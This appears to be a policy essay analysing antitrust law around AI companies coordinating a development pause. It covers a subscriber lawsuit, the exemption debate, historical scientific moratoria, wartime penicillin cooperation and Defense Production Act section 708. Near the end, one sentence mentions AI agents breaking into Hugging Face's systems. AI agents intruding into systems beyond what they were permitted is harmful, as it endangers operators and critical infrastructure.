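In September the suit was only a complaint on behalf of a proposed class, and the companies had not responded to a request for comment the day after the filing. Defendants in such cases usually begin by asking the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that the complaint describes no illegal agreement.

The plaintiffs would also have to show that the agreement harmed them or was about to. A six-day-old agreement can't have delayed many models, and three of the four companies released strong new models by mid-November. The plaintiffs would have less difficulty seeking an order forbidding future coordination, because that depends on a threatened loss instead of a past one.

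Damages might be modest by the standards of this industry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agreement made a $20-a-month subscription worth 5% less for six months. Each subscriber would have lost $6 and could recover $18 after trebling, so ten million subscribers could recover $180 million. That is probably not enough to decide the strategy of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The companies may have more to fear from having to hand over their internal messages about each other.

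### Whether public statements amount to an agreement

Four company leaders can publicly favour the same thing without having agreed to do it. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional phone companies that had stayed out of each other's territories of agreeing not to compete there. One chief executive had said in public that moving into a neighbour's territory might bring in quick money but wouldn't be right. The Supreme Court still found the complaint insufficient, because each company could have had its own reasons to stay where it was. Customers need facts that point to an agreement, not just to similar behaviour.

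The subscribers' evidence is arguably weaker than the evidence against the phone companies, which had at least behaved alike. The replies to Amodei's essay set no date or limit. Amodei had also written that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging, and will require government support". This suggests there was no secret deal, because people who have already made one don't usually announce that they need permission, though they might do so on a lawyer's advice.

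An agreement can also form in public. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors asking them to impose the same restrictions on competing cinemas. Each letter named all eight recipients, so every distributor knew what the chain had asked of the others. They largely complied, and the Supreme Court allowed the lower court to infer a conspiracy although nobody had proved that the distributors talked to each other. An open essay that asks rivals to slow down together, followed by their public approval, resembles the letter, but the rivals have not complied as the distributors did.

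Airline passengers had more success using public remarks as evidence. In a suit that began in 2015, they accused four US airlines of agreeing to limit the number of seats they offered. They quoted executives who had praised "capacity discipline" to investors and at conferences, and could also point to actual limits on capacity. The judge allowed the case to proceed in 2016. American and Southwest later settled for $45 million and $15 million without admitting wrongdoing.

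The AI subscribers' strongest argument may come from the developers' own statements. Courts take it as a sign of an agreement when companies do something that would hurt them unless their rivals did it too, and the developers describe slowing down in those terms. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all postponed training runs in the same month, a plaintiff could quote their remarks about the prisoner's dilemma to argue that none would have done so without assurances from the others. Anthropic's six-week delay doesn't fit that theory well, because Anthropic announced it alone and its rivals had not matched it by early December.

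Shortly before Amodei's essay, Altman reportedly told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals. That remark is also more useful to the plaintiffs than anything he posted on 12 September, because it shows that at least one company was considering an agreement, though not that anyone made one. On the public evidence, the claim that an agreement existed in September looks weak, but private messages or matching delays could change that.

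The FTC can challenge more conduct than subscribers can, because the FTC Act also covers unfair methods of competition that fall short of an agreement. In 2006 the FTC settled a case against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupon inserts, which had told investors on a call the terms on which it would end a price war with its only rival. The rival had not accepted, but the FTC treated the remarks as an invitation to collude. Anthropic's June offer to pause if others verifiably did so was similarly conditional. The comparison is limited, because Valassis was trying to raise prices and an essay on public policy has much stronger protection as free speech.

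### The fight over an exemption

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem in his September essay, where he wrote that it would help if the US government mediated discussions between companies "or at least" enabled them. To enable them, the government wouldn't have to take part, but it would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

A waiver that covered only conversations would be narrower than Amodei's own plan, which includes limits on the rate of progress. The companies could discuss a limit but might break the law by adopting one. An agency can promise not to sue, but customers and states could still sue unless Congress changed the law. The president has some power to approve agreements between companies under the Defense Production Act. An American waiver also wouldn't bind the European Commission, which could look at how a pause affected European customers.

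Altman welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but wrote that OpenAI did not need "to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin". He and Amodei may both be right, since they seem to have meant different activities. Companies can start on audits and common tests under existing law, but agreeing to limit the pace of development carries much more antitrust risk.

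Senators had been working on an antitrust exemption for AI companies before the essay appeared. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that they had secured a narrow one in the defence policy bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations. Lawmakers often attach unrelated measures to this bill because Congress passes one every year. After 12 September, a provision that might have passed with little notice became part of a heated argument about whether AI companies could be trusted.

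The administration was hostile to an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He worried that new rules would keep challengers out while the exemption let established companies stop competing with each other. The administration later dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, which describes the requested exemption as broad. Republican Senator Josh Hawley told a Senate hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

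Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, but asking for both an antitrust exemption and regulation is weak evidence of bad faith. Companies that sincerely wanted to slow down would also need an exemption so they could agree to do it, and regulation to bind the companies that were unwilling. The financial motive deserves more attention than it got. When each developer spends billions on training to keep up with the others, much of that spending gives none of them an advantage. If they all spent less and kept their prices the same, they might lose few customers and save a great deal of money. Such a cartel could look the same as a safety pause for months.

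The terms of an antitrust exemption would distinguish a pause from a cartel better than the companies' motives would. An exemption that expired after a year, required companies to publish every agreement, excluded agreements on prices and customers, and let new companies join could still support a pause but would be of little use to a cartel.

Critics on the other side of politics were no less hostile to the request. Hanley and Rao (2026), in the Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse". But they don't reject safety talks between the companies, and they propose a way to structure them "until real leadership arrives in Washington".

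Antitrust specialists mostly opposed an exemption too. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of them about it and published their answers without names. The most common view was that existing law is adequate but guidance from the agencies would be useful. One respondent warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another thought the real need was regulation, because the major developers had shown they lack the right incentives. At least one was open to an exemption, fearing a slippery slope if companies coordinated explicitly without any special rule.

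One respondent objected even to the idea that ordinary antitrust law can balance safety against competition. Such balancing conflicts with the engineers' case, and the respondent thought it would also invite agencies to excuse other restraints for whatever social goal was in fashion. An exemption from Congress would at least keep safety out of the ordinary test, but the respondent preferred agency guidance, which is easier to withdraw when the technology changes.

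Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, is more worried that cautious companies may avoid safety cooperation, even though much of it would probably survive in court. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason. He wants Congress to protect a narrow set of safety agreements but opposes a general exemption.

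The two camps disagree less than they seem to about testing and sharing information, where guidance might be enough. They disagree more about a pause, because guidance doesn't stop customers from suing. The Chamber's respondents offered no way for companies to agree to a pause without legal risk, and some of them may think there shouldn't be one.

### What existing law already allows

Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. That is true of most safety work, but the main legal routes are much less useful for coordinating release timing.

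| Route | Sharing safety information | Agreeing on timing |
|---|---|---|
| Agency review letter | Well suited | Possible to ask, but customers could still sue |
| Standard setting | Well suited to common tests | Only indirectly, through a test that models must pass |
| Research joint venture | Well suited | Excluded by law |
| Petitioning government | Only as part of the petition | Companies can ask for a limit but not adopt one meanwhile |

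A company can request a review letter by describing a plan to the Justice Department and asking whether the department would sue. The department may answer that it doesn't intend to, that it does, or that it declines to say. Even a favourable answer describes only its present intention, so a later administration could still sue. Felstead suggests that developers had not asked by 2025 because a refusal to answer would leave them worse off. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Several of the Chamber's respondents liked this route, and one asked for "prompt (!)" replies. A six-month wait for a letter would make a three-month pause much less useful.

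The agencies could also issue general guidance. Until December 2024 they had guidelines on cooperation between competitors, with "safety zones" for low-risk projects. One zone covered companies with a combined market share of 20% or less, and another covered research where at least three independent rivals were doing comparable work. A project that included all the leading AI developers would be unlikely to qualify for either. Ferguson is hostile to an exemption but may not oppose guidance. As an ordinary commissioner he voted against withdrawing the guidelines, and the agencies have since opened an inquiry into replacing them.

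**Standard setting.** Developers could write common safety tests through a standards body. Federal law requires courts to judge such bodies under the rule of reason and limits the damages they might owe, but these protections don't extend to the companies that take part. A standard that models should pass a test before release can affect timing. Each company would then release its model whenever it passed, which is easier to defend than a shared release date.

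Companies can also use standards to collude against a competitor. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, argued that plastic conduit was a fire hazard and packed a fire-safety association's meeting with people who voted to keep it out of the association's code. The Supreme Court allowed their competitor's antitrust claim to stand. An AI developer could do something similar by pressing for a test that its own models pass easily and an open-weight rival's can't.

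The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects competitors who do research together under a contract. Courts must judge these joint ventures under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the agencies owe only actual damages if they lose. In the invented example above, that would cut damages from $180 million to $60 million. Joint work on safety tests would probably qualify for the Act's protection.

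The act would not cover a pause, because it excludes agreements that restrict what the members sell or, in most cases, their research outside the venture. A shared release date falls under the first exclusion, and a shared limit on training falls under the second. Felstead proposes that Congress add an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, as long as the process is transparent, limited in time and open to review. The American carmakers' 1955 patent agreement is a reason to insist on those conditions, since it too began as joint research into a public danger.

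Congress went further for cybersecurity in 2015 by exempting companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats or help each other counter them. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for "frontier model risk". The draft covers information and assistance, so it would let one developer warn another about a dangerous capability, but it probably wouldn't let them agree to stop work in response.

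Competitors may jointly ask the government for a law that restrains them all. The Supreme Court established this in 1961, in a case about railways that had campaigned for laws to hurt the trucking industry. Such requests are protected from antitrust liability even if the companies' motive is to suppress competition. The protection would cover a joint request for a legal limit on the pace of AI development, and much of the July staff statement, because it called for government support. The subscribers concede this. By November, Amodei was proposing legislated speed limits, which would not need an antitrust waiver.

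Asking Congress for a law is the only one of the four routes that could produce a binding limit on timing without exposing the companies to suits from their customers. But the protection covers only the request, not a private agreement made while waiting for an answer. If Congress took two years to pass a law, the companies would have to keep competing in the meantime or each decide independently to slow down.

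Even a deal with a government can attract an antitrust inquiry. In 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen each agreed with California to meet stricter emissions standards than the Trump administration wanted. The Justice Department investigated whether the four had illegally coordinated with each other. It closed the inquiry months later, in early 2020, without taking action.

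## Scientists' moratoria that governments took over

In three fields, scientists restrained themselves before governments took over, whereas AI companies that ask Congress to limit their pace have to keep competing until it does. Nuclear physicists withheld papers but continued their experiments, much as an AI developer might delay a release while it trains the next model. Geneticists in 1974 and influenza researchers in 2012 stopped some experiments.

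### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1940

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, began thinking about nuclear chain reactions in 1933. By 1935 he wanted physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries to share dangerous results only with each other. He predicted that people would find this premature "until it will be too late to take any action", as quoted in Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 history based on the physicists' papers and on interviews. Leading British physicists rejected the idea, partly because they thought his chain reaction wouldn't work.

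The discovery of uranium fission in December 1938 made a nuclear chain reaction much more plausible. On 2 February 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a group in Paris, that he might soon send a cable asking for secrecy. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot-Curie and mentioned his own work on fission but not secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and in March Joliot-Curie's group published its finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons, which a chain reaction needs.

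Szilard's group finally cabled a full plan on 31 March. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, which would prove who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers. The editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly all important American physics papers, also joined, which left the French as the main group that had not agreed.

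Joliot-Curie refused about a week later. He believed in open science, but he and his colleagues also worried that if they held back and others published, they would lose the credit and might then struggle to raise money for industrial nuclear power. They doubted that everyone would comply with a plan that came, as far as they knew, from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. They also thought the Americans had already leaked the main facts. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official 1945 account, blames the refusal on a letter in the *Physical Review*. The cables Weart found point instead to a press report that confused the Washington group's harmless result with the important one.

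Szilard wanted the Americans to keep withholding their results anyway. He argued that Joliot-Curie would eventually have to do the same, because the Americans could read his results while he couldn't read theirs. Columbia published instead, so nobody tested this prediction. The next French paper, on 22 April, estimated that each fission released three to four neutrons. It prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

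A year later, American physicists succeeded. In April 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin proposed a censorship committee to the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, and soon began writing to journal editors. Editors sent Breit the fission papers they had doubts about. He usually circulated each paper to a subcommittee of six, then told the editor whether to print it. The wider scheme covered American scientific journals in every field of possible military interest.

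Smyth calls the arrangement "purely voluntary" and very successful. Weart writes that it had "no government participation", which is slightly too strong because the six included Lyman Briggs. Briggs directed the federal Bureau of Standards and chaired the government's uranium committee, but that committee had left censorship to the physicists.

In June 1940, while Breit was still setting up his system, two Berkeley physicists published a paper on making neptunium, the first step towards plutonium, because they hadn't seen the connection with bombs. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Breit's cause. Other results stayed secret, including a measurement that Fermi had reluctantly withheld at Columbia. It showed that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so could be used in a reactor. German scientists got this wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough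 of.

The biggest change between 1939 and 1940 was the war. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". France and Britain had withheld their own fission papers since September 1939, so an American who kept quiet no longer expected Joliot-Curie to publish first. Breit also had the backing of an official committee, and needed the consent of only a few editors instead of every laboratory. His promise that papers would be published later with their original dates probably helped too, but it can't explain the difference by itself, since the 1939 plan had also protected priority.

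The government then took over by hiring the physicists. So many of them went into war work that the committee had almost nothing left to screen. In 1946, as the army loosened its secrecy rules, the *Physical Review* began printing withheld papers (APS News, 2024).

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

Recombinant DNA joins genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s, researchers learned to put such DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and some feared that an altered strain might spread disease.

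In a letter published on 26 July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and eight colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The signers admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that waiting would delay worthwhile research.

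The signers were better placed than Szilard had been, because several of them led the field. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had developed the method for cloning genes in bacteria, and Paul Berg had already postponed one of his own experiments. They also involved the government from the start by asking the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to appoint a committee to write safety rules.

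The letter provided for no inspections, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". The moratorium lasted seven months in its original form. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and concluded, though not unanimously, that the research should resume under strict rules.

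The NIH turned their recommendations into guidelines, which it issued on 23 June 1976. The guidelines required stricter precautions for experiments that seemed more dangerous. Physical precautions ranged from ordinary good practice to airlocks and exit showers. Researchers also had to use weakened bacteria for some experiments. At the middle of three levels of weakening, only about one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory.

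Donald Fredrickson writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by then the voluntary agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists". Fredrickson was the NIH's director and had an interest in showing that his rules were necessary, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate his colleagues' impatience. Some of them had been waiting for almost two years.

The NIH enforced the guidelines, which weren't law, through its grants, since it paid for most of the research and could withhold money from anyone who ignored them. At first they bound only research that the NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Other federal agencies soon agreed to require the same of their own grantees.

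This left out companies that took no federal money. Boyer had co-founded one, Genentech, two months before the guidelines came out. A committee of federal agencies concluded in 1977 that only a new law could cover all the research in the country. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills, but scientists campaigned against them and none passed. Companies could follow the rules voluntarily, but one obstacle was the NIH's limited power to protect any trade secrets they submitted for review. In late 1978 the government asked regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration to use their existing powers over the private sector instead.

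Grants didn't prevent every breach, either. On 1 March 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, learned that they had inadvertently broken the guidelines by cloning the rat insulin gene in a carrier that had only provisional approval. Insulin had commercial as well as scientific value, and other groups were also trying to clone the gene.

The rules were also hard to relax. Fredrickson writes that they needed revision within six months, partly because their drafters had consulted too few experts on infection. The revision took effect only in January 1979, after long public hearings. It exempted many experiments that scientists had come to consider harmless. The guidelines remain a condition of NIH grants, though NIH (2026) has proposed replacing them with a policy covering biological hazards more generally.

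### Influenza and other pathogens, 2012 to 2026

In 2011 two research groups altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread between mammals. The US government asked the journals *Nature* and *Science* to leave out the details, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012). The journals eventually printed both studies in full, but by then leading flu researchers had stopped this kind of work.

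| Start | Measure | Whom it bound |
|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | Pause on experiments on how H5N1 spreads | 39 researchers who signed a letter |
| October 2014 | US hold on money for work that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Federally funded researchers |
| May 2025 | Presidential order to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function" research | Federally funded researchers |
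| July 2026 | Ban on federal money for such research | Institutions that take federal life-science money |

The first pause was supposed to last 60 days (reported at the time by Richards in *A Call to Stop H5N1 Research*), but it went on for a year while governments reviewed their safety rules. In October 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that scientists should restart wherever their governments had approved the work. Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led the two disputed studies, were asking to resume their own research.

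The researchers ended the pause in January 2013 without waiting for the United States, and work could restart in the Netherlands, Canada and China, among other places. The NIH, which had paid for both disputed studies, was still deciding which experiments it would fund, according to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends*. Kawaoka, in Wisconsin, therefore couldn't resume, as WGBH's *Scientists put an end to moratorium on bird flu research* (2013) explains.

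The US government imposed its own pause in October 2014, after accidents with dangerous pathogens at federal laboratories. It stopped funding new projects and asked everyone already doing such work to stop voluntarily, regardless of who funded them, according to BioWorld's *Regulatory front* (2014). The pause affected 21 projects, and the NIH later let ten of them continue. In December 2017, the government replaced the pause with a special review for the riskiest proposals. It widened these reviews in May 2024, but a year later President Trump ordered agencies to suspend the research while they wrote a stricter policy.

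The suspensions covered far more than pandemic flu. Agencies stopped 40 projects, about half on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy. The American Society for Microbiology complained that some of the experiments had been standard practice in tuberculosis research for more than 40 years. Its members lose grants under such orders, but the complaint is plausible, since tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. The geneticists of 1974 had asked for restraint on two closely described types of experiment. Officials using a much broader definition stopped more research, including some that probably posed little risk.

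The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026) relies on researchers' own statements and the threat of losing funding. Applicants must state in writing whether their work could make a pathogen more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as by helping it spread. If it could, an independent board reviews the proposal, and agencies may not fund work that meets the policy's full definition of high-risk research. The board may also audit up to 25% of the statements in which applicants answered no. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

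Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for tighter control, told reporters that the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

### Companies without grants

The threat of losing federal funding deters universities more than companies. As with a fine for racing, the less often the board catches false statements, the larger the penalty must be to deter them. If the board audits a quarter of statements, the penalty must be more than four times what a laboratory gains by lying. Five years without federal grants could close a university laboratory, so the threat may work even if the board audits far fewer. But a company that has no grants and wants none would lose nothing from the penalty.

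The government acknowledges this gap. It only "strongly" encourages institutions without federal money to adopt similar controls, though it warns that failing to do so may hurt their chances of getting federal grants or contracts later. It also says that stopping all such research would require a new law, as the committee of federal agencies concluded about recombinant DNA in 1977.

Frontier AI developers get most of their money from customers and investors. A government could make restraint a condition of its contracts, but the contracts would have to be worth more to a developer than a lead over its rivals. AI developers also don't need anyone like Breit's journal editors to release a model, since they can sell it directly to the public.

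Scientists compete too. The first to publish a discovery gets most of the credit, and the runner-up may get almost none, so a few weeks can matter as much to a physicist as to a company. In the fission case, Joliot-Curie refused partly because he feared losing priority and the money that came with it. The geneticists also made a real sacrifice when they stopped their own experiments.

But priority is easier to protect during a pause than revenue. A journal can record the date it received a paper and print it years later with the credit intact. Patents can do something similar for commercial rights. Stanford University applied for one on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, in the middle of the moratorium. A developer that holds back a finished model can't reserve the customers it would have won. (Neither device helps with experiments that nobody has done yet, so the geneticists still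 risked losing some discoveries to anyone who cheated.)

The geneticists also had less reason to cheat, because they had to publish a result to get credit for it, and publishing would have revealed the breach. An AI developer, by contrast, can profit from a secret training run. The geneticists' apparently perfect compliance without inspectors is therefore weak evidence that AI companies would keep a similar promise.

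Szilard suggested paying young physicists extra if they withheld papers, because they hadn't yet made their names and so had more to lose by not publishing. Paying AI companies to wait would cost far more, and the companies would have a reason to exaggerate their losses.

Companies that make DNA to order are a closer parallel to AI developers, because they compete for paying customers. Careful suppliers screen their orders because someone could order pieces of a dangerous virus, but rivals can save money by not screening. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy under which researchers with federal life-science funding must buy only from suppliers that screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

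Privately funded laboratories may still buy DNA from any supplier. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. The Initiative campaigns for a law that would cover all suppliers. Major American suppliers have endorsed legislation for the whole US market, and bills were before both houses of Congress in November.

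## Wartime penicillin and government-sponsored agreements

During the Second World War, the US government had leverage over drug companies that research agencies don't have over privately funded laboratories. It decided who got scarce steel and equipment, and it took most of the penicillin the companies made. This leverage helped it get rivals to work together. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, a president can still arrange this kind of cooperation and give participating companies some protection from antitrust suits.

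### Making penicillin in wartime

Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin's effect on bacteria in 1928, but until the early 1940s nobody could make enough even for a clinical trial. It was so scarce that doctors recovered it from patients' urine and reused it, as *Technology transfer, intellectual property, and the fight for the soul of WHO* recounts. In 1941 the Oxford researchers Howard Florey and Norman Heatley went to the United States to look for help producing it.

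American companies already grew moulds in large vats to make other chemicals. Pfizer, then a maker of food ingredients, had produced citric acid this way since 1919, according to *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History*. An Agriculture Department laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, searched for moulds that yielded more penicillin. Two wartime agencies ran the wider effort. The Office of Scientific Research and Development organised the research, and the War Production Board controlled industrial materials.

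The companies had reasons to avoid working together. One that shared its methods might be helping a future competitor, and one that built fermentation tanks could lose its investment if somebody found a way to make penicillin chemically. They also had to consider antitrust law. Time reported in 1941 that many manufacturers imagined the "hot breath" of Thurman Arnold, the government's chief antitrust prosecutor, on their necks.

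The government dealt with that fear across war production in two steps. In 1941 the attorney general, Robert Jackson, announced that he would not prosecute industry committees that the government's production office had approved, though the antitrust division would still go after companies that the price-control agency suspected of colluding illegally. In 1942 Congress let the chairman of the War Production Board shield joint actions from antitrust suits by certifying that they served the war effort.

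Companies shared only some of their research. In December 1941, officials and several drug companies agreed that each company would do its own research and keep the government informed, and that the government could pass on a company's findings with its permission. Merck and Squibb then agreed to share results with each other, and Pfizer joined them later in 1942. Because a company could refuse permission, the exchange was somewhat less free than *Alexander Fleming* suggests. That biographical article credits an "unprecedented free exchange of technical information" with speeding up manufacturing. Companies had most reason to guard the details of running large tanks and purifying the drug, since those would decide who could sell cheaply after the war. They pooled more of their work on making penicillin chemically, which didn't produce a usable process.

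The War Production Board considered 175 possible producers and chose about twenty. It looked for experience with penicillin or fermentation, trained staff and suitable buildings, according to Medicines Law & Policy's *Ensuring IP rights aren't a barrier to scaling up* (2021). The Army helped the chosen companies get equipment, and another office worked on production bottlenecks. The government also spent nearly $8 million on its own plants and let companies write off much of the cost of theirs on an accelerated tax schedule. In return, the board decided how to distribute all the penicillin. Most went to the armed forces, and a major aim was to have enough for the D-Day landings in June 1944.

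| Year | US penicillin output, in billions of units |
|---|---|
| 1943 | 21 |
| 1944 | 1,663 |
| 1945 | More than 6,800 |

Treating one serious infection could take a million units or more, so the 1943 output was enough for perhaps 20,000 patients. Output grew about eightyfold in 1944 and fourfold in 1945.

It's hard to tell how much of this growth came from cooperation. Over the same period, companies moved from growing mould in bottles to growing it in deep tanks, and researchers found much better moulds. Some companies might have done this alone, though probably later and with less steel available. Britain expanded production more slowly, but it also had air raids and shortages of workers and raw materials, so the comparison doesn't show how much cooperation contributed.

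### Patents and prices after the war

During the war the government in effect forced companies to license their penicillin patents to it. After the war, an international agreement divided patent rights among the participating companies and gave the American and British governments free licences.

The price of penicillin fell from about $20 per 100,000 units in 1943 to less than ten cents in 1949, because many companies knew how to make the drug and no single patent kept others out. The wartime partners did not end up controlling the price, but they benefited from having learned large-scale fermentation partly at public expense, and some bought the government's plants for about half their original cost.

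The companies then turned to newer antibiotics that they could patent. In 1958 the FTC brought a case over one of them, tetracycline, and later found that five companies with roots in the penicillin programme had conspired to fix its price. An appeals court set that decision aside in 1966. The case centred on how Pfizer obtained and licensed its patent, so it is weak evidence that the companies had learned to collude at wartime meetings.

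### Section 708 of the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act at the start of the Korean War. Section 708 covers voluntary agreements, in which competitors cooperate with the government's approval, and "plans of action" for carrying them out. The original version protected any "act or omission" that the president requested under such an agreement (White & Case, 2020). Congress later replaced this immunity with a narrower defence and far more supervision, which the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* describes in detail.

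| Stage | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| Starting | The president finds that conditions may directly threaten national defence or preparedness for it. A Senate-confirmed official can then lead the talks, normally with the attorney general's approval. |
| Drafting | A government official chairs the meetings, and the attorney general and the FTC's chairman attend or send delegates. The public can attend unless the subject is confidential, and the chair sends a full transcript to both agencies. |
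| Approval | The official in charge certifies that the agreement is necessary. The attorney general finds that no agreement less harmful to competition could reasonably do the job. |
| Operation | A federal employee attends every meeting. Companies keep records and open them to the government, which can change or end the agreement at any time. |
| Renewal | The agreement expires after five years unless officials repeat their findings. |

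A company that follows all this has a defence in civil and criminal antitrust cases, including those under similar state laws, whether customers, states or the federal government bring the case. The defence doesn't prevent lawsuits. The company has to prove that the agreement covered its actions, and it loses the defence if the government did not actively supervise the agreement or if the plaintiff shows that the company acted in order to violate antitrust law. By contrast, Latta (2026), a House amendment for an AI antitrust exemption, would have let the attorney general or the FTC decide whether companies were acting in bad faith.

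Section 708 does not protect talks that companies start among themselves, so it could not have covered the exchange between Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis on 12 September 2026, which no official had started.

### The pandemic agreement

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals ran short of masks and gowns. On 12 May 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) announced a public meeting for 21 May to draft an agreement on distributing medical supplies (FEMA's *Meeting To Develop Pandemic Response; Voluntary Agreement* (2020)). FEMA published the agreement in mid-August in *Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020). In December, FEMA (2020) activated the first plan of action, a national strategy for making protective equipment and deciding who should get it. Four more plans followed in May 2021.

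Suppliers that jointly decide which customers get a scarce product come close to dividing up a market, which courts usually condemn automatically. Section 708 let them do this with officials present. When the participants met in 2025, the first hour was open to the public and the second was for signatories only, according to FEMA.

Supervision on this scale takes time and people. Almost seven months passed between the first announcement and the first plan, long enough for an AI developer to release one or two new models. Just Security, a website on law and security, similarly criticizes the usual ways of getting antitrust clearance because they often take months. AI developers could avoid some of the delay by drafting an agreement in advance, including a plan to pause if a model fails an agreed test.

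Staffing may be harder to fix. FEMA acknowledged it might not have had enough trained people to manage its powers under the act during the pandemic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). An official who supervised talks between AI developers would also need to understand training runs well enough to notice when a conversation about safety turned to prices or customers.

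The government has since used section 708 for nuclear fuel and munitions. For nuclear fuel, the Justice Department approved agreements meant to secure enough capacity at every stage of the supply chain, from mining to reprocessing. In June 2026, Pentagon official Michael Cadenazzi said the munitions talks allowed suppliers to "essentially collude" to solve supply problems (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon aims to sidestep collusion violations through Defense Production Act*, 2026).

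### Could it cover a slowdown?

Section 708 was in force in early December 2026. It is one of the few provisions of the Defense Production Act with no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. Most of the act's powers were due to expire on 30 September, but a stopgap law extended them to 11 December (Congressional Record, 2026). That law took effect when the president signed it on 2 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). The act's definition of "national defense" is not among the permanent provisions, so a lapse could leave some doubt about what section 708 covers.

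Some people who work on AI policy have suggested using the act to protect a joint pause. The idea seems to have played little part in the 2026 debate, which was mostly about whether Congress should create a new exemption. The president had not publicly started a section 708 agreement on the pace of AI by early December. A pending bill to renew the act until 2031 would create a subcommittee on AI and other emerging technologies, but it would study how they affect national defence and how industry and government could use them.

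Section 708 does not limit agreements to those that increase production, which leaves room for an agreement to go slower. Agreements must "help provide for the national defense", which the act defines to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, a president could plausibly find that more capable agents threatened such infrastructure.

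The law's history suggests otherwise, since the section's title refers to the "expansion of production capacity and supply", and the agreements on medical equipment, nuclear fuel and munitions were all meant to supply something. A plaintiff could argue that Congress never intended to protect companies that agree to make less progress. The attorney general would also have to explain why a less restrictive agreement, such as one on common security tests, wouldn't be enough.

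An agreement aimed at a specific danger would be much easier to justify than a general cap on how fast developers may improve their models. For example, if a new model could find security flaws in the software that runs power stations, developers could agree to hold back all models with that ability for 90 days while operators fixed the flaws. This would protect infrastructure fairly directly. A general cap would have a weaker link to any particular threat and would do more harm to competition.

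Either agreement would need a willing president. Congress wouldn't have to vote, and the FTC's chairman, who is suspicious of exemptions, would have to be consulted but couldn't veto it. But Trump rejected the call for a slowdown, and his administration, which sees a lead over China as vital to national defence, is unlikely to certify that national defence requires going slower.

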